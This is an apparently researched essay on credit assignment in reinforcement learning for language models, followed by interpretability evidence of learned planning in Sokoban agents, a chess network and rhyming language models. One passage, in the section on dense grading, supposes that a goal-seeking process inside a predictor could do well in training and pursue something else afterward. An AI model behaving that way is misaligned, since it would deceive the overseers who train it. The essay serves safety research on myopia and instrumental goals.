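Likelihood training provides far more information than pass-or-fail scores do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of text offers at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. At the later rate, a 300-token text offers about 900 bits, roughly a thousand times as much as one pass-or-fail score. For reasoning answers longer than 10,000 tokens, the essay estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. It adds that these figures are upper limits, and that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little value.

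The ceiling limits how finely training can shape each step. Suppose each of the 290 tokens before the algebra answer involved a separate choice between a better and a worse option. Learning all 290 choices takes 290 bits, so a trainer needs at least 330 attempts at a 30 percent success rate and about 3,600 at 1 percent. A policy gradient needs many more, because each score mixes the effects of all the choices. Training needs fewer attempts if one change improves many tokens at once, as a habit of checking units would. When success is rare, broad habits are much easier to train than individual token choices.

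### When every attempt fails

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because the group's average reward is 0 and every token's multiplier is therefore 0 − 0 = 0. With eight attempts per group and a 1 percent success rate, this happens in 92 percent of groups. The failures contain a little information, about 0.12 bits per group, but the group baseline discards it. A fixed baseline of 0.01 would give every token in a failed attempt a multiplier of −0.01, which would weakly discourage what the model had tried. The model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats prompts on which a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails as the useful ones.

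Attempts with the same score can also differ greatly in quality. Of two failed attempts at a math problem, one might set up the right equation and make a mistake in the last line, while the other is nonsense. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. Between 39 and 47 percent of attempts completed at least one subgoal, such as picking up the right object, but failed the task. Fewer than 27 percent succeeded.

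When the whole group fails, the partial successes give no learning signal, as Wang and colleagues describe. Their description is not exactly right for a mixed group, where GRPO gives a partial success the same negative multiplier as a complete failure and so discourages the good early steps.

### The argument from dense grading

In another essay from 2023, porby argues that frequent grading leaves less room for intermediate steps that serve a later goal. A predictor gets a grade for every output, without waiting for the episode to end. Over trillions of predictions, these grades leave few goals that a model could have and still do well in training. An agent that gets few rewards relative to the number of situations and actions it faces is far less constrained. It also has to learn actions that serve a later goal before it can get any reward.

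porby limits the claim in two ways. Dense grading says little about behavior in situations unlike the training data, so a goal-seeking process inside a predictor could perform well in training and pursue something else afterward. Every stage in the development of such a process would have to improve the predictions, however, which porby thinks makes it unlikely. porby also presents the argument as a set of expectations that still need testing.

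In likelihood training, every token gets a score, and each score compares the token with a fixed target. The argument combines these two properties, but reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, can provide frequent scores without a fixed target.

### A score at every step with the same best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Let Φ(s), the *potential*, be any number that depends on the situation s. For a step from s to s′, their method adds

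F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. With γ = 1, these additions cancel in pairs over an episode, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential is zero at the end, every route gets the same total addition, −Φ(start), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

In the two-token example, a natural potential is the model's current chance of success, which is 0.30 at the start, 0.20 after A and 0.70 after B. The first token now gets a score before anyone knows the outcome.

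| Answer | Original reward | Score for the first token | Score for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then success | 1 | −0.10 | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| A, then failure | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| B, then C | 1 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| B, then D | 0 | +0.40 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

Each total is the original reward minus 0.30. The first token's scores equal the critic's one-step signals in the previous section.

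The potential Φ can be unrelated to algebra. If it counts the commas written so far, each comma earns a point, and the last token loses a point for every comma in the answer. The model gets frequent scores, but the comma points cancel, so the best policy is still the one that gets the most answers right.

In a policy gradient where each token gets credit for all the rewards from its own position onward, the added terms sum to −Φ(sₜ), and the token's multiplier becomes R − Φ(sₜ). The potential is then a baseline, so the average gradient stays the same too. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that store value estimates. Shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates, so it gives the learner a head start without changing its goal.

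Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy. For example, an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero.

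How often a model is scored doesn't by itself make its steps more or less instrumental. For example, likelihood training could grade only one randomly chosen token in each existing text. Scores would then be rare, but no output would get credit for what it leads to.

| | A score for every token | One score per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Ordinary likelihood training | Likelihood training that grades one token per text |
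| Stand-in for the outcome | A critic's signals, or a shaped reward | A checker's pass or fail |

The output route is closed throughout the top row and open throughout the bottom one. We can tell which row a scoring method belongs to by whether changing a token's consequences would change its score. A refitted critic's score for B would change, as in the previous section, but B would still be the target in a reference text that contains it.

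porby's point about constraints survives for fixed targets, which tell the model which of many acceptable tokens to write. Shaping adds just as many scores without making a loose reward any tighter, because every route that was best before is still best.

Many step scores estimate the outcome. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on whether complete solutions were correct, and proves that the model's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. The method then labels a step as an error if the score drops too far. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) improves a critic's estimates by showing it other attempts at the same problem along with their rewards. When a person marks a line as valid algebra, that score doesn't depend on the outcome, because the line stays valid even if the model later goes wrong.

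### Does training need a score for each step?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare process supervision, which records the true reward at each step, with outcome supervision, which records only the total. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then use the fitted rewards as if they were observed data.

This works because different attempts pass through the same situations. If two attempts have identical second halves but their totals differ by 1, the difference must come from the first halves. With n attempts of H steps each, N candidate reward functions and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

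H^(3/2) √(C log(N/δ) / n).

C is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain it. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data as episodes get longer.

The result is less reassuring for language models. The situation at each token is the entire text so far, so attempts with different openings never reach the same situation later. When discussing a method for learning from preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole texts. If a policy doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens, that ratio exceeds a million.

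Process supervision as they define it also differs from a teacher marking each line. In the algebra problem, the true reward is zero on every line except the last, so the process data and the outcome data contain the same information. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how much a teacher's judgment of each line would help.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) finds that when a model collects its own attempts, learning from outcomes is often feasible but can be exponentially harder than learning from a reward at each step. In a two-step problem constructed to show this, the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² when the model sees the reward for each step, but exponentially in d when it sees only the total. The difficulty comes from not seeing the separate rewards rather than from long delays,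 since the problem has only two steps.

Jia and colleagues also explain which outcome-based scores are safe to use as step rewards. Suppose a routine opening leads to success 90 percent of the time, whatever the model writes next. After an unusual opening, one continuation always succeeds and the others always fail. The current model uses each opening half the time and finds the right continuation after 10 percent of unusual openings, so its overall success rate is 50 percent. The table adds up the scores along the best route from each opening.

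| | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine opening | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Unusual opening | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 | 1.0 |

Rewarding each step with Q, the expected outcome after that step, favors the worse route because it counts the routine opening's good prospects twice. Rewarding each step with its advantage favors the better route, because a route's advantages always add up to its success rate minus 0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy as rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward.

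Experiments have given mixed results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes Lightman and colleagues' study of verifiers, models that judge candidate solutions to mathematics problems. People checked each reasoning step, and a verifier trained on their labels improved performance by about 8 percent compared with one trained on final answers. The verifier was used to choose among finished solutions, which is a different task from supplying rewards while a policy learns. *RAPID* (2025) cites DeepSeek's experience that process rewards may not be effective in reinforcement learning, because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer is on the right track.

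### Credit for reaching a milestone

Wang and colleagues use events in the environment to divide long tasks into shorter ones. Their method, BEACON, detects milestones such as picking up an object or heating it. Each action before a milestone gets a reward that shrinks by 5 percent for every step between the action and the milestone. BEACON then compares these rewards only among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's ordinary credit for the final outcome.

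The table shows success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions when several attempts reach the same state. WebShop is a simulated online store, and the tasks in ScienceWorld are simple scientific experiments.

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
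| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

On ALFWorld, the share of attempts that gave a useful signal rose from 23.7 to 82.0 percent. Likelihood training on ideal demonstrations, which compares every token with a fixed target, reached only 43 percent success there.

Wang and colleagues also found that GRPO often gave the same action positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another, although the model was in the same state each time. At the peak, this happened to more than 40 percent of repeated actions. The average credit can still be right, since B's credit in the two-token example also changes sign depending on whether C or D follows. But these sign changes mean that more attempts are needed before the average becomes clear, and milestones reduce that number.

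Milestone rewards also change the goal that a step is rewarded for helping to reach. If picking up the key were a milestone in the five-room example, the robot's first move left would earn credit for leading to the key, even in an attempt that never reached the exit. If someone changed the lock so that the key no longer worked, the milestone reward would still encourage the robot to fetch it, and only the credit for the final outcome would discourage that.

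*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps milestones tied to the outcome. It identifies states that recur in successful attempts and traps that recur in failed ones, then weights each by how reliably it goes with success or failure. With this method, a useless key would gradually stop counting as a milestone.

### Credit for making a difference

Another approach measures a decision's contribution by comparing it with an alternative. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions by searching and reading documents. They restore the search tools to their state at a saved point in an attempt, then run both the chosen action and an alternative from there. The same frozen model finishes both branches, and the difference in final score is one sample of the chosen action's credit. If the chosen search and the alternative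 are equally useful, the chosen search gets no positive credit on average.

Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a predictor supplies a provisional credit, d. With probability q, the trainer also replays the decision, observes a difference D, and uses

d + (D − d)/q

instead. Suppose d = 0.2, q = 0.25 and D = 1. The credit is 0.2 without a replay and 3.4 with one, so the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1.0, which equals D even though the prediction was poor. The price is an occasional very large correction.

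Meng and colleagues prove that the average update equals the gradient of the expected final score, provided they choose the alternative without looking at the action it will replace. They tested their method on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that each require several linked facts. When a correct response needed both the right answer and all the supporting evidence, the method scored 56.7 percent on HotpotQA and 36.8 percent on MuSiQue, which was 4.2 and 3.9 points higher than a method with access to the same replays. The advantage built up over many updates, but the effect of any single update remained uncertain.

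Hindsight methods avoid some of this replaying. Zhang explains that they reweight past actions based on the outcome that followed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this idea to refine the estimated value of each step in long tasks.

Finer estimates can also add noise. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for individual steps, and sets the mixture for each decision based on how unlikely the model's response was. It reports higher average success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop than the methods it was compared with.

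Crediting steps individually directs them more precisely at the outcome when the credit estimates each step's effect on the final score. GRPO rewards a redundant search in a successful attempt, while Meng and colleagues' method gives that search no credit on average if the alternatives would have done as well. Individual credit makes a step less outcome-directed only when it is based on something other than the outcome, such as a person's judgment that the step is valid.

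### Stronger pressure or a weaker signal

Rare rewards may increase the pressure for instrumental steps, as in porby's video game, where the only reward is for winning. Or they may provide such a weak and noisy signal that they mostly make existing habits more or less common.

When success is rare, training learns little, but what it learns is still entirely about the outcome. If success becomes 50 times rarer in the two-token example, answers that begin with A succeed 0.4 percent of the time, and those that begin with B succeed 1.4 percent of the time. The pull on B's score falls from +0.08 to +0.0016, but it is still positive, and only because of what follows B. With the average reward as the baseline, the number of attempts needed for the average pull to be twice its typical error rises from about 29 to about 3,000.

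Long answers add more noise. A study by He and colleagues examined models that reason in text before each move in puzzles and other tasks. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, moves made up only about 4 percent of a three-billion-parameter model's tokens. The model's uncertainty about those tokens correlated with how much the final score varied between attempts (0.54), but its uncertainty about the reasoning tokens did not. When the researchers reduced the updates to reasoning tokens and emphasized uncertain moves, a smaller model's success rate on Sudoku rose from 16 to 81 percent. The reasoning still matters because it affects which move the model chooses, but crediting all of it equally seems to have obscured much of the useful signal.

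Rare success also limits which instrumental steps training can select, because a reward can't strengthen a chain of steps that the model has never completed. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works on language models only when the required change is small. Developers therefore often begin with likelihood training on examples of similar behavior, which makes success common enough to reinforce. The model then learns much of the chain from likelihood training, and the outcome reward makes the model use it more often.

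Experiments with very small updates support this view. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* trained a small add-on to a model's weights with outcome rewards and found that the model learned mathematics as well as when all its weights were trained. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its scores carried at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on had three million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, and raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent.

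Twenty-six bytes can't store a separate adjustment for each step of thousands of solutions, so the update must have changed how the model used abilities it already had. It was a Qwen model, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed larger updates. Larger updates also helped more on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 produced 87 percent.

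Likelihood training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 percent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that the reward separates useful features of an answer from irrelevant ones, whereas likelihood training has to reproduce them all. The 2026 essay uses a similar argument to explain why reinforcement learning beats likelihood training even on a model's own successful answers. The argument can't fully explain that result, because a policy gradient without a baseline makes exactly the same update on those answers as likelihood training does. The remaining differences include whether training uses failed attempts and how often the model writes new answers. Morris and colleagues' likelihood training used answers from another source, so their comparison changes the data as well as the method.

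A small amount of information per episode can still add up over many episodes. Thinking Machines calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went through 5.3 million episodes, which could supply up to 5.3 million bits. A small change can also have a large effect if it selects between whole strategies, such as answering at once or working backward from the goal. Twenty-six bytes are too few to build planning from nothing, but they could make a model more often use planning it had already learned.

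## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can look for planning directly by examining a network's activations while it works. Knowing how the network was trained helps them interpret what they find, because it can rule out some sources of planning. If a model was trained only to predict existing text, its planning can't have come from outcome rewards. Text is likewise ruled out as the source for a network that learned only from rewards.

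### Reading a plan and changing it

The simplest tool is the linear probe, which turns the activations at one position, h, into probabilities for the possible answers, softmax(Wh + b). Researchers fit W and b on examples where they know what the network went on to do. If the probe then predicts the network's later behavior on new examples, the activations contain information about that behavior.

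But the network may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model doesn't need a plan. The paper also discusses the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" either way, so it didn't choose "is" in order to write "Austin".

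Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write both the later word and words that lead up to that word. Researchers test such causal claims by changing activations partway through a computation. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), add a vector that stands for a particular idea (*steering*), or copy in activations from a run on a different input (*activation patching*). If the output changes as predicted, those activations probably matter to it.

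Even a successful intervention may not show why the model chose a token. In the earlier example, "For breakfast she peeled", suppressing "orange" in the activations might change the next word from "an" to "a". That would mean the model's guess about the fruit influences the article, which rules out cognitive myopia. But "an" is also the most accurate prediction for a text about an orange, so a consequence-blind model would write it too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model writes "an" in order to bring about "orange". Showing that would require a case where the best immediate choice differs from the most useful one.

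### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, provides such cases. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in search or model of the rules. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations from one move to the next.

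The network was rewarded for intermediate steps as well as the outcome. It lost 0.01 for each move, gained 1 for each box pushed onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gained 10 for completing the level. With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a reward 50 moves away kept 22 percent of its value. Most moves could still lead to positive reward only later. After 250 million moves of training, the network solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

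Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if ever. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. The box probes on the middle layer, given activations from the three-by-three patch around a square, scored about 0.93 out of 1 for each direction. Probes given the same patch of the board instead of the activations scored about 0.4. Probes trained to predict the network's move a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse, so the network seems to store its plan as routes across the board rather than as a list of moves.

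The researchers then tried to change the plan. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box to reach its target. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

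| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In another 200 levels, taking an immediate reward prevented the network from earning a later one. A box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earned a reward of 1 immediately but blocked the corridor. The network solved none of these levels at its normal speed. It solved most of them when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which gave it more computation before it had to move. Adding the vector for the player entering the corridor produced a similar improvement without the extra time. Changing the network's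 representation of a later step therefore made it give up an immediate reward. This result is relevant to both cognitive myopia and the third sense of myopia, choosing an output for its effects.

Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million, and fitted new probes to each copy. The plan representations had largely formed by the end of that period. Over the same period, the network began to solve more levels when given extra time.

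In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and found that extra time began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. They also tested interventions on hard levels, where a plan matters more than on the simple levels Bush and colleagues designed.

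| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of the probe (F1) | Average success of intervention | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a success if the researchers could redirect the network in at least one alternative direction without getting a box stuck. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but changing what it read almost never changed the network's actions. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's warning that a probe can decode information the network doesn't use.

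The same network sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60 percent faster during these detours, which suggests it had learned to give itself more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compared several complete plans by their value, though they have low confidence in this negative result. A network can therefore form and improve a plan without the kind of search programmers write by hand.

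Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method. They found sets of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent movement in one direction. When a channel is active at a square, the network tends to push a box from that square in the channel's direction. Learned weights extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

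These networks started from random weights, so training must have produced their planning. This partly answers Turner's challenge to explain why policy-gradient updates would produce a planner, by showing that they did here. Which part of the training was responsible is less clear. Errors at later moves could adjust activations up to 20 moves earlier, which is the hidden-state route, and a critic shared the network's layers. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard image-processing network that carries no activations from one move to the next, so the hidden-state route between moves can't be necessary for planning.

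### A chess network that learned from search

In chess, by contrast, a network looks ahead although no reward adjusted its moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally searches through continuations before it moves, but they switched the search off and used only the network's immediate choice.

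The developers of this version trained it with supervised learning rather than by having it play. The training data were an earlier model's records of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many continuations, and the network learned to match the search's preferred moves from the position alone. This is likelihood training with an unusual source of targets. Each position was a separate example, so no error from a later position could reach the activations for an earlier one, and the network's own choice never changed what came next. But the search had looked ahead, so the network could match its moves better by looking ahead too. A second output estimates whether the player will win, draw or lose, and training it also favors shared layers that carry information about how the game will end.

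Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Leela has to choose the knight move without receiving the later positions as input. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activations for the square where the rook would land affected the choice of the knight move.

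Researchers patched activations from a slightly altered position into a chess network, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 percent. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The researchers also found a part of the attention mechanism that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, changed the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for its landing square on an untrained copy of the network.

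This is strong evidence against cognitive myopia in hard positions. It isn't evidence for or against the other two senses, because the network had no later prediction to prepare for and no consequences to influence during training. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their work and found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly between positions.

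Lookahead doesn't always decide Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, and concludes that learned priors, meaning general preferences for certain moves, override the lookahead. A network can therefore contain forward-looking computation without acting on it.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case in a language model, which *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, the model's activations already contained components for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.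 They could also insert a word such as "green", and the model would end the line with it, even though it didn't rhyme.

Suppressing the rhyme changed the middle of the line as well as the last word, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions and shows that the model was not cognitively myopic. It doesn't show that the model was trying to reach a rhyme in the way a reward would encourage. Human poets choose their words to set up a rhyme, so a model that predicts poems accurately has to guess the rhyme early to predict the words before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also already been trained as an assistant, so the ability could have come from any stage of its training.

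Testing base models, which have only been through pretraining, helps settle where this rhyming behavior came from. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for the other, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token. Without steering, one model continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

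Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before a rhyme lead up to it. They took the second line of a couplet, removed its last word, and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. Every model, including the base models, produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of this could reflect the topic, since a line about darkness may end in "light" without any plan. The method allows for this by comparing second lines that follow the same first line but were steered toward different rhymes. Base models aren't trained on outcome rewards, so their rhyme planning can't come from such rewards, except through any model-written text in their pretraining data. Instruction-tuned models also rhymed better than their base versions, though better rhyming doesn't by itself show more planning.

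Researchers disagree about where a model stores the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) fitted probes to activations at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, these probes predicted the rhyme word, about eight tokens ahead, much better than probes on the tokens after the break. But on ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

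Ma and Rui then patched the line break with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer changed the rhyme as intended in up to 63 percent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never worked, although the probes had found the rhyme at the line break in those models too. Patching the last word of the first line worked in nearly all the larger models. Most of them therefore seem to get the rhyme directly from that word and not use the copy at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, five small parts of the attention mechanism carry the rhyme from the word to the line break and account for about 90 percent of the effect there.

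This weakens part of Maar and colleagues' case for planning in small models. Much of their steering changes the activations at the last word of the first line, which is a lot like changing that word in the prompt. Even a model with no plan would then produce a different rhyme. Their test with the first line removed is better evidence, because it examines the words the model had already written.

The rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B is also relevant to value myopia. The first word of the next line, such as "and", hardly depends on the rhyme, so the information is useful mainly for later positions. Pre-caching would produce this pattern, but patching can't show which errors during training put the information at the line break. Only experiments like the stop-gradient training described earlier can show that.

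### Planning a word or a line of code

Shorter plans are easier to test. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". All the models did well when the answer was "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar test, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left, but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

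In the successful cases, activations for "accountant" fed into others that promoted "an". Setting the "accountant" activations to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom used it to shape the words before it.

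These results concern cognitive myopia, since the best prediction of the article depends on the noun. They don't isolate the effect of reward, because the models Hanna and Ameisen discuss in most detail had been through instruction tuning, and Alibaba trained those with up to 14 billion parameters largely to imitate bigger Qwen models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B as it wrote short Python programs. One task was to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which Python writes as "[1]" because it counts from zero. While the model was writing the comma after the list's name, its activations already promoted the later "1". When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.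 On the carrot couplet, the same model wrote a valid rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", with no sign of a plan, since the activations for "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

### Comparing a model before and after further training

An early study of what fine-tuning adds examined only behavior. In 2022, two researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and four fine-tuned InstructGPT models more than 1,000 prompts, each offering two answers labeled "A" and "B". One answer was harmless and the other contained insults or falsehoods, and the prompt told the model to choose each with equal probability. The researchers measured only the probability of the label. Three of the four fine-tuned models avoided the offensive answer's label noticeably more than the original models did.

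The researchers had hoped to test for value myopia by detecting whether a model accepts a worse next token to do better on later ones. They soon realized that a model could avoid "A" simply because the offensive text was already next to that label in the prompt, without anticipating later tokens.

A commenter raised a broader objection. Suppose a plain language model reads a heading that says the following dialogue contains nothing offensive. If the assistant in the dialogue chose "A", offensive text would probably follow and make the heading false, so an accurate predictor gives "A" a low probability. A second model trained to imitate the first without the heading will also steer away from "A", although it was never trained with rewards. The two researchers planned to compare prompts that required the model to repeat the whole answer with prompts that required only the label, but the commenter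 expected a competent predictor to pass that test too.

Most of the fine-tuned models had not received policy-gradient training either. OpenAI had trained them on human demonstrations and on model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. Choosing whole answers by their rating still gives early tokens credit for what follows, as in the earlier example of keeping only successful answers. The test therefore can't distinguish the effects of policy gradients from those of likelihood training, or anticipation from a learned tendency to avoid certain labels.

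Nainani and colleagues compared activations as well as behavior. Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve, their method classified 24 as clear cases of either planning or improvising one token at a time.

| | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks solved by planning | 100% | 54% |
| 11 tasks solved by improvising | 100% | 100% |

The base model often planned too, but badly. When asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, both models had activations for the "2" in the last bracket. The base model also had activations for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves existing planning rather than creating it.

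The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers chose tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, so the base model could only do as well or worse. They also searched both models for features they had learned to recognize in the base model, which makes it harder to find any that instruction tuning created. Google tuned Gemma 2 with both likelihood training and reinforcement learning from human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

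The GRPO experiments on Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B did isolate the effect of outcome rewards, and their results support the same conclusion. Training made effective openings more common but barely changed how the models continued from a given text. We would expect this if outcome rewards mainly affected when a model uses abilities it already has. But the experiments compared outputs, not activations, and two models can compute similar next-token probabilities in different ways.

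The Sokoban networks started with no such abilities, so training had to build them. Bush and colleagues' method for following that process would also suit a language model learning from checkable answers. Researchers could save copies of the model during training, fit new probes to each, and steer the later copies with vectors from the base model. If those vectors still changed the plan, the model would have kept its earlier way of planning and perhaps learned to use it more often. If only vectors from the later copies changed the plan, training would have either built a new mechanism or changed how the model represents the old one.
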